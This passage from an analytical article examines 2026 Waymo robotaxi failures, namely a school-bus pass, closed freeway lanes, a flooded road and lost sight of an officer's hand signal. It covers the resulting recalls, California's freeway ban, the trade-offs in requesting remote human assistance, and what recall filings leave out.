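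The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, and it sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Meanwhile, four human drivers passed the bus. An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the Waymo drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. A fifth human driver, behind the Waymo, also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

The car stopped when it should have and asked about the right thing, and it would have obeyed the law if it had kept waiting. The assistant's answer was the kind of error that h measures in the earlier formula. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and its account doesn't explain the answer. The video may have been unclear, or the assistant may have seen other drivers going past and concluded that the signals were off.

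With the earlier figures, asking immediately would have been a poor choice even with a very reliable assistant. The average penalty for asking is 15, but if a bus usually finishes loading within a minute, the penalty for waiting for it is at most 10. The car could therefore wait for the length of a normal bus stop and ask only if the bus was still there, when it was more likely to have parked.

Waymo could also accept one assistant's answer that the signals are on, but require a second assistant to confirm that they are off. If an assistant wrongly says they are on, the car loses a little time, but if an assistant wrongly says they are off, the car may drive past children. If each assistant missed active signals once in 100 cases and their mistakes were independent, both would miss them once in 10,000. The true rate would be higher, because both would be looking at the same pictures.

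### Freeway construction zones

Between April and November 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes. The events up to June come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the later entries from Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | A car in Phoenix drives past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone |
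| 19 April | There are five more such entries in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 8 June | Waymo decides on a recall, which covers 3,871 vehicles |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to return to freeways with updated software |
| 1 October to 6 November | There are eight more closed-lane events |
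| 9 November | There are three more |

After the April entries, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. The restriction did not prevent the May entries, which happened in another region and in a different way.

The June recall report says the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. It says the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the zones. Like the missed cones discussed earlier, this error raises no uncertainty, so the car doesn't request help. In the Bay Area, some cars may have detected the cones but driven between them to avoid another hazard. That would resemble the school-bus failure, in which one goal overrode another.

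Waymo needed separate remedies for cars that missed the cones and cars that saw them but gave priority to other hazards. The June software improved the recognition of construction zones and gave them more weight relative to other hazards. It also made a car slow down when the car detected that it might be in such a zone. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to allow more remote assistance once a car had entered one.

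Remote help is of limited use before that point. In the earlier examples, an answer takes 30 seconds, and a car at 65 mph covers about 870 metres in that time. To get advice before reaching the cones, the car would have to ask almost a kilometre ahead, when its cameras probably couldn't make out the closure yet, or slow sharply in fast traffic. On a freeway, advance notice of planned works is therefore more useful than a fast remote assistant. Emergency closures come without such notice, so the car has only its sensors and any time it gains by slowing down on weak evidence.

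By 29 June, every car that could drive without a human had the new software, but the eleven entries in October and November still happened after the update. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back the traffic behind them (a traffic break). It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

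A traffic break is ambiguous because each patrol car, taken alone, looks like a slow vehicle, which drivers on a freeway would usually overtake. Officers signal drivers to stay back through the way the patrol cars move together and through their roof lights. Waymo has not explained how its software interpreted the scene, but the June remedy had improved the response to emergency vehicles only where the car detected that it might be in a construction zone.

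On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The restriction applies to the company's permits for deployment and driverless testing (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). The DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said that the cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other cities too, but continued to drive on ordinary streets and to test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel.

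Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". The cars entered closures at least 24 times in seven months, which is hard to describe as isolated, although it might be a small share of all the closures they passed. Before it lets the cars back on freeways, the DMV wants proof that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has not said when that might be.

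The entries also came in clusters, with 12 of the 13 in spring taking place on two days. Because the cars share their software, the 13 entries may represent only a few separate failures. If Waymo could detect the first entry in a cluster within minutes, it could close that stretch to the rest of the fleet. The recall report doesn't show how far apart the seven entries on 18 May were, so it is unclear how many of them this would have prevented.

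Waymo filed a second recall over closed freeway lanes on 19 November. It covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet, and according to Rivers the company had no final remedy by 30 November. For now, the cars stay off freeways, which is the most dependable way to prevent such errors but leaves them no better at recognising a closure.

### Flooded roads and hand signals

In two other recalls of 2026, the cars had noticed the important thing in the scene and still did the wrong thing.

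On 20 April, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, but slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Slowing makes sense for a puddle and gives a car more time to assess the road ahead, but a car can lose control in deep water even at low speed, so slowing without stopping was a poor compromise. The same day, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that might flood. It recalled 3,791 vehicles after this one event.

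The recall over hand signals followed a collision. A car had obeyed a police officer directing traffic, and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A human driver who had seen an officer signal "stop" would assume the order still applied if a van then hid the officer. A planner that keeps a belief about the scene can do the same, but one that reacts only to the current view may treat the hidden signal as cancelled. It is not public whether Waymo's software made that mistake. The company completed an update on 6 November.

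Hand signals also matter for the blackout remedy. If a car treats dark traffic lights as four-way stops and asks for help less often, it will more often have to interpret an officer's gestures on its own.

### How the causes differ

| Case | Apparent cause | Did the car ask for help? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout | More requests than assistants could answer promptly | Yes | Information about outages, earlier alerts |
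| School-bus recall | Clearing the way took priority over staying stopped | Not stated | New priorities |
| Austin, 12 January | An assistant gave a wrong answer | Yes | Not stated |
| Construction zones, Phoenix | Cars missed the closures | Not stated | Better recognition, information about planned works |
| Construction zones, Bay Area | Cars missed the zone or gave priority to another hazard | Not stated | Better recognition, new priorities, lower speed |
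| Flooded road | The car slowed for the water but did not stop | Not stated | Limits on where and when the cars drive |
| Hand signals | The car lost sight of an officer | Not stated | Software update |

Changing the threshold for requesting help would have solved few of these problems. A higher threshold would have shortened the queue for assistants during the blackout, but it would also have made the cars more likely to go ahead everywhere else. A lower threshold would have lengthened the queue without helping the Austin car, which did request help. It would probably have done little for the Phoenix cars, which seem to have detected no uncertainty. In the school-bus recall, its effect would depend on whether the software assessed the risk of moving before it cleared the way for the bus.

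The remedies can also conflict. Since June, a car that enters a freeway construction zone can get more remote help, but if a large closure confuses dozens of cars, they may all ask for help at once, as they did in the blackout. Waymo is also reducing confirmations at dark signals, though these would sometimes have caught a car that had misread the scene. Only Waymo can check how often that happened.

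### What recall filings leave out

Waymo's recall reports are the most detailed public accounts of these failures, but they have large gaps. The field for the cause of the defect is blank in the reports on school buses, construction zones and floods. The cause sometimes appears in the description of the defect instead, as it does for the school buses. The flood report doesn't explain why the car carried on. NHTSA also told Waymo that this report lacked the required description of a remedy, and asked for an amended version.

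None of the three reports states whether the cars asked for help, how certain their software was, or what an assistant could see. Those details would show whether a car's software had registered uncertainty or was confident in a wrong decision. The school-bus report mentions a "successful validation" of the new software without describing the tests, although most of the incidents NHTSA later identified happened after the update.

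The recall forms were designed with faulty parts in mind. In the field for the percentage of vehicles with the defect, Waymo enters 100% each time because all the recalled cars ran software with the same fault. Any of them could have made the mistake, but the figure doesn't show how often they did, or how many times they handled a closure or a school bus correctly.

The lists of events may also be incomplete. The construction-zone report says that Waymo restricted freeway driving in May because of the seven entries and "other events", which it doesn't describe. Events are also more likely to become public if someone records them. The bus in Austin had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms, and another driver filmed the car at the traffic break. Hardly anyone films a robotaxi that wrongly pulls out past a queue of trucks but causes no harm. Cars that wait too long are missing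 from recall reports because a needless stop is seldom a safety defect. The blackout figures are public because the utilities commission asked for them.

Known failures alone therefore don't give a failure rate. For example, if the cars met 1,000 freeway closures a week between 1 October and 9 November, the eleven closed-lane events in that period mean they went wrong at about one closure in 520. If they met 50,000 a week, they went wrong at about one in 26,000. The first rate would justify keeping them off freeways until Waymo had fixed the problem, while the second might compare well with human drivers, who also drive into closed lanes. The crash comparison in the previous section can't show which rate is closer to the truth, because none of these events caused an injury. The events also can't show whether the June software helped. Waymo listed 13 entries in the spring and 11 in the autumn,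 but it has not published how many freeway miles its cars drove or how many freeway closures they met in either period.
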